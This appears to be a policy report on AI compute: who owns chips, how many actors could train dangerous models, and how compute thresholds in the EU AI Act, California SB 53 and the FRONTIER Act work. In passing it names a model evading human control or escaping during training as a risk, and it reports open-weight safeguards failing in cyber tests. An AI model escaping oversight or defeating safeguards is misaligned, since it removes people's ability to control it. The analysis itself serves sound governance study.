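Company filings are more reliable on spending, leases and contracts, because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. They are especially useful when a company is about to list its shares, as with the disclosures by SpaceX, Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. But companies seldom report how they divide their chips between research and other uses, and state laboratories generally don't make such filings because they have no investors.

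Hiring records give early warning, as Meta's recruitment drive did. Job advertisements show which skills a company is looking for, and public career profiles show where people with experience of large training runs have gone. These records are incomplete because some people don't publish their career histories, and a secret government project would tell its staff not to. A count of experienced staff also doesn't show whether they work well together or get enough chips from their managers.

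Only an audit could measure research share and utilisation directly. An auditor with the software logs that record which job ran on which chip could add up the chip-hours for each purpose and find failed runs and unreleased models. The auditor would need the original logs, since staff may manipulate the summaries, as teams at xAI reportedly did. To estimate efficiency, the auditor could have the company train several models of increasing size and compare the results with those of known developers. The largest test would probably still be much smaller than a frontier run, so the auditor would have to guess whether the company could manage the full size. Companies have little reason to allow such access voluntarily, so outsiders will mostly have to rely on the weaker signs unless a customer, insurer or government insists on an audit.

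## Estimating how many actors could build dangerous systems

Governments that worry about dangerous AI want to know how many actors could build it, because the risk rises with the number. If each capable actor independently had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 15% with eight actors and 45% with thirty. Counting actors by the chips they own greatly overestimates the number for some dangers and greatly underestimates it for others.

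Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name four abilities that could become acute risks: automating cyberattacks, helping to design biological weapons, producing targeted disinformation and evading human control. They expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in general-purpose models that need a lot of compute to train. A sensible first step is therefore to count the actors that could build such a model.

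### What the chips alone would allow

The world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100 chips in operation at the end of 2025. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilisation, so there was enough compute for about 490 such runs at once. For runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, the number is about 100.

This arithmetic assumes that owners use all their chips for training and can connect them in blocks of the right size, and that each chip trains in 16-bit format at half its 8-bit speed, as an H100 does. With the lower estimate of 12 million H100e in operation, the number of runs falls from 490 to 370. With 16 million H100e at the 11% utilisation reported for xAI, it falls to about 135.

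Counting the compute needed for experiments reduces the number much further. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. A developer that divided its compute in the same way would need 10^27 FLOP in total to produce one model with a final training run of 10^26 FLOP. Over a year, 16 million H100e at 40% utilisation supply 2 × 10^29 FLOP, enough for 200 such programmes, or for 40 that each end in a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If half the chips were running finished models, there would be enough for only 100 or 20 programmes respectively.

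Even 20 is more than the number of frontier developers, which is probably between six and ten. The larger problem is that we can't tell from the number of possible runs who would carry them out. Google, a single actor, had about 4 million H100e in operation, enough for more than 120 of the 490 runs.

### Forecasts count models

Published forecasts also start from compute, but they allow for how developers have divided it in the past. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) give a median forecast of 165 released models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 103 to 306), and 81 trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (90% range 45 to 148).

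The forecast starts with the total compute available for AI, which it projects to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates (3.4 and 6.3). It allocates 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute. The ranges come from repeating the calculation 1,000 times with different inputs.

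When applied to 2020–2023, the method gave 90% ranges that contained all the true counts. This is a weak test, because the ranges were wide and the method drew on data from the same years.

The method assumes what share of all the computation spent on training released models goes to the year's largest run, and this share limits how many developers can manage a run of that size. A share of 50% allows at most two developers, while 5% allows twenty. Kumar and Manning drew the share from a distribution centred on about 16%, which allows six. They chose this distribution partly because they expected more developers to join the frontier, so the figure of six is an assumption, not evidence of how many there will be.

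Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method, projecting the cost of the largest training run, the number of notable models released each year and the number close in size to the largest. It forecast about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across scenarios) and 235 by 2030 (61 to 528). Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is 24. The two forecasts agree fairly well, but both extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database.

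### Models, developers and capable actors

A developer can release many models, so a forecast of 81 models does not mean 81 developers. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. These came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of the models. Three of the 33 generate video, so they are not general-purpose models.

The number of developers above a compute threshold also differs from the number of capable actors. One of the 12 was the Saudi oil company Aramco, which is not generally considered a leading AI developer. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not counted because their models used less than 10^25 FLOP, although both companies were close to the frontier within months. A secret government laboratory could also be capable without having released anything.

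The number of models close in size to the largest should be much steadier than the number above a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning expected 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest each year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. If each developer at that level releases about two a year, there are seven or eight such developers. The number of models above a fixed threshold grows mainly because the frontier moves past the threshold, so that growth need not mean that more actors are reaching the frontier.

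### A count by stages

A better estimate would count who has the chips, who would use them to train a leading model, who could train one now, and who could train one within a year. No one has published such a count, and the ranges below are rough judgements for late 2026.

| Stage | Number of actors | Clear cases | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls enough chips | 20–40 | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave, OpenAI, Anthropic | Chinese companies, smaller clouds, HUMAIN |
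| Would use them for a leading model | 10–20 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Moonshot, Alibaba | Microsoft, Amazon, other Chinese companies, Mistral |
| Able now | 6–10 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Moonshot | Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi |
| Able within a year | 8–15 | The six above | The four above, Microsoft, Amazon, other Chinese companies |

The table counts an actor as having enough chips if it owns or rents 32,500 H100e, which is enough for one run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Nine companies clearly have that many. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* does not break that total down by company, but between five and twelve Chinese companies may have enough. The 5% excludes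 smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Smaller owners might add another 8 to 20 actors. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, which lists Nvidia chips as of October 2026, puts Tesla at about 66,000 H100e. The first phase of Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN project, at 18,000 GB300 chips, comes to about 45,000 H100e. Some actors in the first row share chips. Oracle, for example, owns the chips at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and leases them to OpenAI, so the two companies could not both train on them.

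The **willingness** criterion excludes Oracle, CoreWeave and most of the smaller clouds because their business is renting out chips. Governments have also tended to buy chips more often than they build models. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the American think tank CNAS, tracks 185 government-backed AI projects, of which 59% are for infrastructure such as data centres and 32% for models. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 H100 equivalents each (Sieker, 2025). Once open, each will have enough chips for three simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but a site that serves many users may not give any one of them enough chips for such a run.

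Willingness is the hardest stage to estimate because it can change in a day. A government that thought its security depended on having a leading model might order public computing centres, or companies on its territory, to hand over their chips.

Six developers have recently released models at most about three months behind the best. Whether a borderline developer counts depends on the test used and how many months' lag is allowed. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, October 2026) lists models from DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi among those that Moonshot's had just overtaken on Artificial Analysis' index. A six-month cut-off would just include Amazon, whose Ergo was about that far behind by Raschka's measure.

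A developer can pass a later stage without passing an earlier one. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of 10^26 FLOP, so it might pass this stage without having the chips that the first one requires. The count should include any developer that has shown the ability, however many chips it has.

Meta needed ten months to get close to the frontier and the newly founded xAI needed 28 months to reach it, so probably only compute owners that already have a working laboratory, such as Amazon and Microsoft, could get there within a year. Some current leaders could also fall behind, which is why the range starts as low as 8.

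An analyst could estimate the number of capable actors by adding up their probabilities of success, which keeps information that a yes-or-no decision about each actor would lose. Suppose thirty actors have enough chips, and the chance of building a leading model within a year is 90% for six of them, 50% for another six and 10% for the other eighteen. The expected number of successes is 5.4 + 3 + 1.8, or about ten. Counting every actor with enough chips would give thirty, which assumes that all of them would succeed.

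### What weapons programmes suggest

States have faced a similar gap between having materials and knowing how to use them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers to argue that tacit knowledge was crucial. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and anyone building them again would partly have to reinvent them.

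*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, describes several cases in which nuclear weapons designers had access to others' documents. The United States set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952 and gave its designers access to everything the first laboratory, Los Alamos, had written down. Their first two tests failed, one so badly that it left the test tower standing. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the original project. Pakistan reportedly received a bomb design from China in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two bombs, but this seems to have done little to speed up its programme.

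None of these cases perfectly isolates the effect of know-how. Livermore's designers were trying new materials and techniques, which might have failed even for experienced designers. The Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry, so it spent much of its four years producing materials. Pakistan comes closest to an owner with everything except experience, but that account rests on news reports that Dennis treats with caution.

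The Soviet Union, Britain and Pakistan all eventually built nuclear weapons. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is likely to make a programme fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. This suggests that many chip owners missing from the "able now" row are delayed, and that a determined one could eventually build a dangerous system.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, has similarly argued that in these programmes, access to materials and published science did not make up for a lack of experienced staff and good management. But such barriers can weaken. According to a Nature editorial, know-how about nuclear weapons may be eroding for lack of tests, while British researchers suggested that the reverse was happening in biology. Dennis notes that copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once depended on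 a technician with "golden hands", but a laboratory can now buy a machine that does it. Training software and AI research assistants could similarly reduce the need for some of the skills of a frontier laboratory.

AI differs from bombs in several ways, most of which make it easier to spread. A finished model is a file that anyone can copy exactly, so a thief who takes the weights has the model, without the building work that a stolen bomb design would still require. Tacit knowledge therefore limits who can train a leading model much more than who can use one.

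It is also easier to gain practice in AI than in nuclear weapons design. A nuclear test is expensive and hard to hide, while an AI team can train small models every day and learn from each. Experienced people are easier to hire too. Dennis reports that the United States had only about 50 fully trained weapons designers at the height of the Cold War, that each took around ten years to train, and that they worked in secret for the state. AI researchers publish papers and change employers, which is how Meta could rebuild its laboratory within a year.

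AI is harder in another respect, because a country that builds a working bomb has reached its goal, while a developer that matches this year's best model will be behind next year. Weapons programmes are therefore a poor guide to how many actors will be at the frontier. They are a better guide to how many will eventually reach some fixed level of ability, which is often what determines the danger.

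### Actors with few chips

Pilz and colleagues explain that as hardware and methods improve, training a model of a given quality gets cheaper, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the largest spenders build better models (the performance effect), so they can stay ahead while others gain the capabilities these spenders had earlier.

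Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that takes 32,500 H100s 90 days to train. If shared progress keeps making training 3.5 times as efficient each year, the rate in Mertens and colleagues' data, another developer could reach the same ability in 90 days with about 9,300 H100s after one year, 2,700 after two and 760 after three. At $2 per chip-hour, using 760 H100s for 90 days would cost $3.3 million.

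Some companies well outside the AI industry each own more than 2,700 H100e. According to the State of AI Report, the trading firm Jane Street has 4,032 GB300 chips and the drug company Roche has 2,176 Blackwell-generation chips. They would still need people who could train a large model, but a training run of that size is much easier to manage than one on tens of thousands of chips.

Some dangerous capabilities require little compute. Pilz and colleagues note that models for predicting how germs interact with their hosts could help in developing biological weapons without being expensive to train. They estimate that training AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein predictor, took 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about three days at 40% utilisation. A threshold of 32,500 chips would miss nearly everyone able to train such a model. Access to biological data and laboratory skill would better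 indicate who could cause harm with one.

#### Open and stolen weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip training. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fit in the memory of about 40 H100s, which together cost about $80 an hour to rent. At least thousands of actors can therefore use a model at this level.

The best evidence of what actors who own compute could do with it comes from cybersecurity, where open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight models' safeguards largely failed to obstruct the tests. An attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with a closed model that got equally far. The simulated network had no active defenders,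 so success there does not prove that the model could break into a well-protected company. But once people have copied an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall it or monitor how they use it.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 per release. A count of chip owners would miss an attacker with that budget.

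The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones does not protect defenders if someone steals a closed model. A thief would get the leading laboratory's latest work immediately and would need only enough chips to run it. The number of actors who could do this depends on how well the laboratories protect their weights, and neither chips nor experience in training models is a useful guide to that number.

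#### Rented chips and reclaimed chips

An actor can also rent the compute to train its own model. At $2 per chip-hour, 32,500 H100s for 90 days would cost $140 million. Adding nine times that amount for experiments brings the total to $1.4 billion, which many large companies and most governments could pay. A cloud company would have to agree to supply the chips, however, and might notice what the actor was doing. Distillation lowers the cost further for actors that can train on a stronger model's outputs.

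Smuggling hides some chips from the ownership figures. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024. That would be enough for a few large training runs, but it is far fewer than the millions of chips American hyperscalers own.

When owners rent out their chips, a count of capable actors can be too high or too low. From early 2027 SpaceX can take back its chips from Anthropic at short notice, so a count based on current users understates what SpaceX could do by the middle of that year. But SpaceX is already counted as a capable developer, and losing the chips would weaken Anthropic, so the number of capable actors might stay the same or even fall. The count would rise by one if an owner with the necessary skill reclaimed its chips after renting out nearly all of them, but Oracle and CoreWeave have not shown that skill.

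### Whether the chip count is too high or too low

The number of actors that could build dangerous systems depends on whether creating the danger requires training a leading model. The table compares the number of actors that could create each danger with the 20 to 40 that have enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Danger | The chip count is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new ability found only in the best models | Too high, by roughly three to five times | Only six to ten actors can train such models now |
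| The same ability, after a year of effort by others | Too high, by roughly two to three times | Most owners are unwilling or lack a working laboratory |
| Cyberattacks with open-weight models | Far too low | Users need a few dozen chips at most, and can rent them |
| Specialised biological models | Far too low | One chip may be enough for training |
| Misuse of a stolen frontier model | Probably too low | Thieves need to get past security, and need few chips |
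| Harm that requires running a model on a vast scale | About right | An owner can download a model but needs the chips to run it |

The last row covers cases in which quantity matters more than having the best model, such as attacking a very large number of computer systems at once. A million H100e could hold about 25,000 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, each able to handle several tasks at a time. An owner that can't train models could run these copies with a few competent engineers, so in these cases its chips are a fair measure of the threat it could pose.

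The first row matters most for dangers that nobody has seen yet, such as a model escaping its developer's control during training or testing. Only a few organisations, all of them known, could cause such an accident today. If open-weight models already pose a danger, a list of companies would miss many of the people who could use them to cause harm, and a government would do better to estimate how many people have the motive and the other skills needed.

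## What this means for laws that use compute thresholds

Several laws use a compute threshold, a set amount of computing, to determine which AI companies have safety duties. Some count the computation used to train a single model. A revoked US executive order also counted the capacity of a cluster of chips, regardless of who was using it. Newer laws and bills add company size, measured by revenue or AI spending. These triggers apply very differently to companies that own chips but don't build models.

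### Computation used in training

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer may argue that its model is less dangerous than the threshold implies. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

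California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", including computation for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has itself used, or intends to use, that much computation. A company that downloads a large open-weight model and adapts it slightly is therefore not a frontier developer under this law.

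Neither law's threshold depends on who owns the chips. If Anthropic trains a model on Amazon's chips, the computation counts towards Anthropic's model just as it would on Anthropic's own chips. Thresholds based on training compute therefore avoid the main error in ranking companies by the chips they own.

Compute thresholds can still pick out the wrong models. Of the four models with similar scores compared earlier, Grok 4 exceeded both the Californian and European thresholds, the slightly better GPT-5 exceeded only the European one, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 exceeded neither. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer in California, since training GPT-4.5 probably took more than 10^26 FLOP, but GPT-5 would not be a frontier model there.

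### Possession of a large cluster

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set a training threshold of 10^26 operations and separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power to the government. The order initially set the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second, counting only machines in a single data centre connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

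The order's threshold for clusters was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak speed, or about 50,500 at their 8-bit peak. The order did not specify which number format to use. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

This trigger would be a poor way to find frontier developers today. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave probably each have at least one cluster that large, but only Google, Meta and SpaceX have recently released models close to the best. A register of these clusters would list four companies that are not frontier developers and leave out OpenAI, Anthropic and probably Moonshot. It would also list Colossus 1 under SpaceX, although Anthropic rents all of it.

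Counting each data centre separately leaves another gap, because three sites with 40,000 H100s each would all fall below the threshold. If a developer could connect the sites well enough to train one model, together they would supply 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation.

The order's training trigger was meant to find developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic could not have avoided it by renting compute. A register of clusters instead shows a government where someone could carry out a large training run and whom to contact about it. For that purpose, the four companies that don't train leading models belong on the list.

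### The size of the company

California puts heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A large one must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. These summaries cover models that outsiders can't test because the developer hasn't released them.

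Counting affiliates' revenue matters for laboratories inside larger companies. Google DeepMind counts as large because of Alphabet's revenue, regardless of its own. A cloud company's revenue does not count towards its customer's unless one company controls the other.

In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating mainly companies rather than models, with a trigger such as a company's spending on AI research and development. That spending includes the experiments that use most of a developer's research compute, which don't count toward a threshold for a single model. A spending trigger would also still cover a leading company in a year when its best new model needed a smaller training run.

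The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, partly follows this approach. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large developer, those figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would need an annual outside audit, and very large ones would also need a licensed organisation to judge continually whether they were controlling catastrophic risks well enough.

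Revenue and spending tests can classify the same developer differently. A start-up that has trained a frontier model, spent $1.2 billion and earned $60 million over three years would be large under the bill but not under California's law. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but had nothing to sell would not be large under either, though its models might be as dangerous as any other developer's. A state laboratory could be in the same position.

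### What is in force in December 2026

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26; more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
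| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14110 | Training above 10^26, or a cluster above 10^20 per second | Revoked in January 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10^26; more duties by revenue and AI spending | Bill in Congress |

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, postponing rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the Commission's oversight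 even though they rent their chips. In November the Commission questioned both companies about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

New York moved towards California's approach before its law took effect. The RAISE Act originally covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version, signed in March 2026, drops the cost test and defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois went further than either state by requiring a yearly audit by an outside party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)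 describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since the leading developers operate in all three states.

Congress could replace that standard. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as audits and incident reports, and its sponsors name all three state laws as targets. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws and would give the federal government power to block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

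### Four actors under each trigger

Four invented companies show how the triggers differ.

- **The landlord** is a cloud company with $10 billion in yearly revenue and 500,000 H100s, 200,000 of them at one site. It has never trained a model.
- **The renter** owns no chips. It has $20 billion in revenue and used 5 × 10^26 FLOP on rented chips to train one of the world's best models.
- **The mediocre owner** has $50 billion in revenue and a cluster of 200,000 H100s. It used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that is a year behind the best.
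- **The distiller** has $100 million in revenue. It rented 5,000 H100s for a month and used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, along with many answers from a stronger model, to train one that is four months behind the best.

The renter and the mediocre owner have each spent more than $10 billion on AI development in three years. The distiller has spent $200 million.

| Trigger | Landlord | Renter | Mediocre owner | Distiller |
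|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Possession of a cluster above 10^20 per second | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Revenue above $500 million, used alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| $1 billion of AI development spending in three years, used alone | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training above 10^26 plus revenue or spending, as in California and the FRONTIER Act | No | Yes | Yes | No |

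Covering a company that only rents out compute is a mistake only if the law is meant to regulate developers. California's law and the FRONTIER Act avoid this by applying their revenue and spending tests only to companies that have passed the training test. A law based on revenue alone would cover compute landlords along with supermarkets and banks. A test based on AI development spending would work better, but lawmakers would have to specify whether chips bought for customers count. The FRONTIER Act counts money "attributable to" AI development and training, which probably excludes spending on chips that others use for that purpose.

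The possession trigger may not cover the renter, although a court might have decided that a company with sole use of a cluster for five years possesses it. The renter is the most capable of the four, so failing to cover it would be the worst error in the table.

The mediocre owner meets every trigger. Its model is unlikely to create a new danger, because other companies released better ones months ago. But the company has shown that it can carry out a large training run, and Meta's recovery suggests that such a company could be near the frontier within a year. It seems reasonable to require the company to register with a regulator and report incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would also count as a very large developer and face the same continual outside assessment as the renter, which is probably more than is justified for its model.

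The distiller meets none of the triggers, though its model is eight months ahead of the mediocre owner's. Counting the computation used to generate answers from the stronger model, the teacher, would make little difference. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so generating 100 billion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter teacher takes about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the European threshold. Another company did most of the computation the distiller benefits from when it trained the teacher.

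Pistillo and Villalobos suggested that regulators assume building on another model in this way can cut the compute a developer needs by up to about tenfold. The distiller's 5 × 10^24 FLOP would then count as 5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. But regulators would have to know about the distillation, and a developer has reason to hide it if distilling broke the teacher model's terms of use.

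California considered another solution in 2024. An early draft of SB 1047, a bill the governor later vetoed, also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That would probably have covered the distiller. But a developer would have had to predict how well its model would perform, which is less certain than planning how much computation to use.

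A law aimed at unprecedented dangerous abilities loses little by missing companies that distill stronger models, because they will seldom be the first to create such an ability. The omission matters much more in a law against misuse, because criminals can use a model that is four months behind the best, especially if its weights are public. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

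The European Commission could partly remedy this by testing the distiller's model and designating it as a systemic risk, even though its training compute fell below the threshold. This would matter most for open-weight models, because the EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). But designating a model after its release would not recall weights that people have already copied.

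### The case for training thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main defence of thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that training computation is the best available first filter for finding general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. More computation tends to produce more capable models. A developer can easily calculate the amount from its chips and running time before training starts, while tests of dangerous abilities require a model to test. Large amounts of computation are also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler did not want computation alone to decide which precautions a developer must take. Models that exceed the threshold would undergo closer tests, and the results would determine the remaining precautions.

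A compute threshold can suggest which models to test but not how capable they are. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, compute was the largest single factor in model performance, but efficiency varied so much, even within one company, that an efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP could match an inefficient one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

If the mediocre owner's model exceeds the compute threshold, closer tests will show that it isn't unusually capable, and the regulator can relax the owner's duties. But if the distiller's model falls below the threshold, nobody has to test it, so tests can't be relied on to correct that error. A first filter should therefore have a low threshold and light duties, and regulators should be able to add models it misses. The EU's law comes closer to this than California's because its threshold is lower and it lets regulators designate models that fall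 below it.

The gap between owning compute and developing frontier models is a good argument against identifying developers by the compute they own, but it supports few of the usual criticisms of thresholds. It does not weaken the case for training thresholds, because they apply to whoever trains the model. Differences in know-how do count against training thresholds, because two companies can use the same amount of compute and get models of very different ability.

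Another criticism of these thresholds is that developers can make a model stronger without adding much to its training computation, for instance by letting it work longer on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per answer can replace about 99% of the training computation. They recommended that thresholds take this into account, but a regulator would find that hard because the developer's customers may decide how long the model works.

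A fixed threshold also corresponds to more capable models each year, because better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. A regulator that wants to catch a particular dangerous ability should therefore lower the threshold over time. If the aim is to cover only the leading developers, the regulator should raise it as their training runs grow.

The FRONTIER Act conflates these two aims. It requires the responsible official to cover the developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and to consider advances in efficiency, but allows the official only to raise the threshold. The official could therefore keep the law focused on the leaders but could not extend it to smaller developers that had caught up with last year's dangerous models. California left open both raising and lowering the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, its Department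 of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check, and both requirements favour computation over test scores.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number. The cases of the four companies suggest that a better law might contain a training-compute threshold for early warning, a spending test for heavier duties, and a power to designate capable models that meet neither criterion.

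### What chip owners can do for regulators

A compute owner that builds no models still knows who rents its chips, how many they use and for how long, and it can switch the chips off. A regulator cannot see or control these things itself, but because ownership is so concentrated, it could reach most of the world's AI compute through a few firms.

Laws could require compute owners to check who their large customers are, who ultimately controls them and what they say they want the chips for. Owners could also have to report customers whose use is large enough for a frontier training run, and suspend a customer's access on a lawful order. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that Executive Order 14110 had begun to require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The EU, state and proposed federal rules in the table above place their duties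 on developers, so a company that only rents out chips has no duties under them.

The power to cut off access would make some other powers easier to enforce. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The order would bind the developer, but if the model was running on a rented cluster, the cluster's owner could stop it within minutes even if the developer refused. That would not help once someone had copied the weights elsewhere.

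A law would have to define the owner carefully, because the company that legally owns a cluster may not be the one that operates it. The special-purpose vehicle that bought chips for Anthropic's use in June 2026, for instance, may have no staff who could check a workload or disconnect a customer. The duty should therefore fall on whoever operates the cluster.

Companies that rent out compute are also imperfect supervisors of their customers. They lose revenue if they turn away a large customer. Some also compete with their customers, as Google does with Anthropic, and could misuse what they learn about a rival's training runs. Reports that go only to a regulator and contain totals rather than details of the work would reduce the risk of misuse.

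The biggest limitation of having cloud companies report on developers is that many developers don't rent their compute from another company. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for nearly half of the compute that the five large American developers were using at the end of 2025. Almost all the rest belonged to the companies using it. Cloud companies could report on OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google, Meta and SpaceX would mostly have to report on themselves.

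### What monitoring can and cannot verify

Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own computation, and that none of them has an independent technical way to check the figures. Cloud billing records are the easiest place to start, because companies already keep them. The records show the type and number of chips, the hours each customer used, and the power and network traffic.

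These records can rule out a large run more reliably than they can confirm one. At its 8-bit peak speed, an H100 would need about 14 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, so a customer that has used fewer H100-hours than that cannot have reached the threshold on those chips. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, the same run takes about 70 million hours. But a customer billed for 70 million hours may have used them for hundreds of experiments or to answer users' questions. Even if it used them all for one run, that run would have reached only 2.8 × 10^25 operations at the 11% utilisation reported for xAI.

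Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A customer could avoid the warnings by dividing its work among companies. If it bought 14 million hours from each of five companies, each would count only a fifth of a 70-million-hour run. Training one model across several companies' data centres is difficult, but experiments and the production of training data are easy to divide. Regulators would need to combine the companies' reports to detect the full amount.

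Software can also guess what chips are doing from their power use, memory traffic and network activity. In one study Ansari cites, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the customers were not trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their training as something else, and it becomes less accurate when customers spread a training run over several providers.

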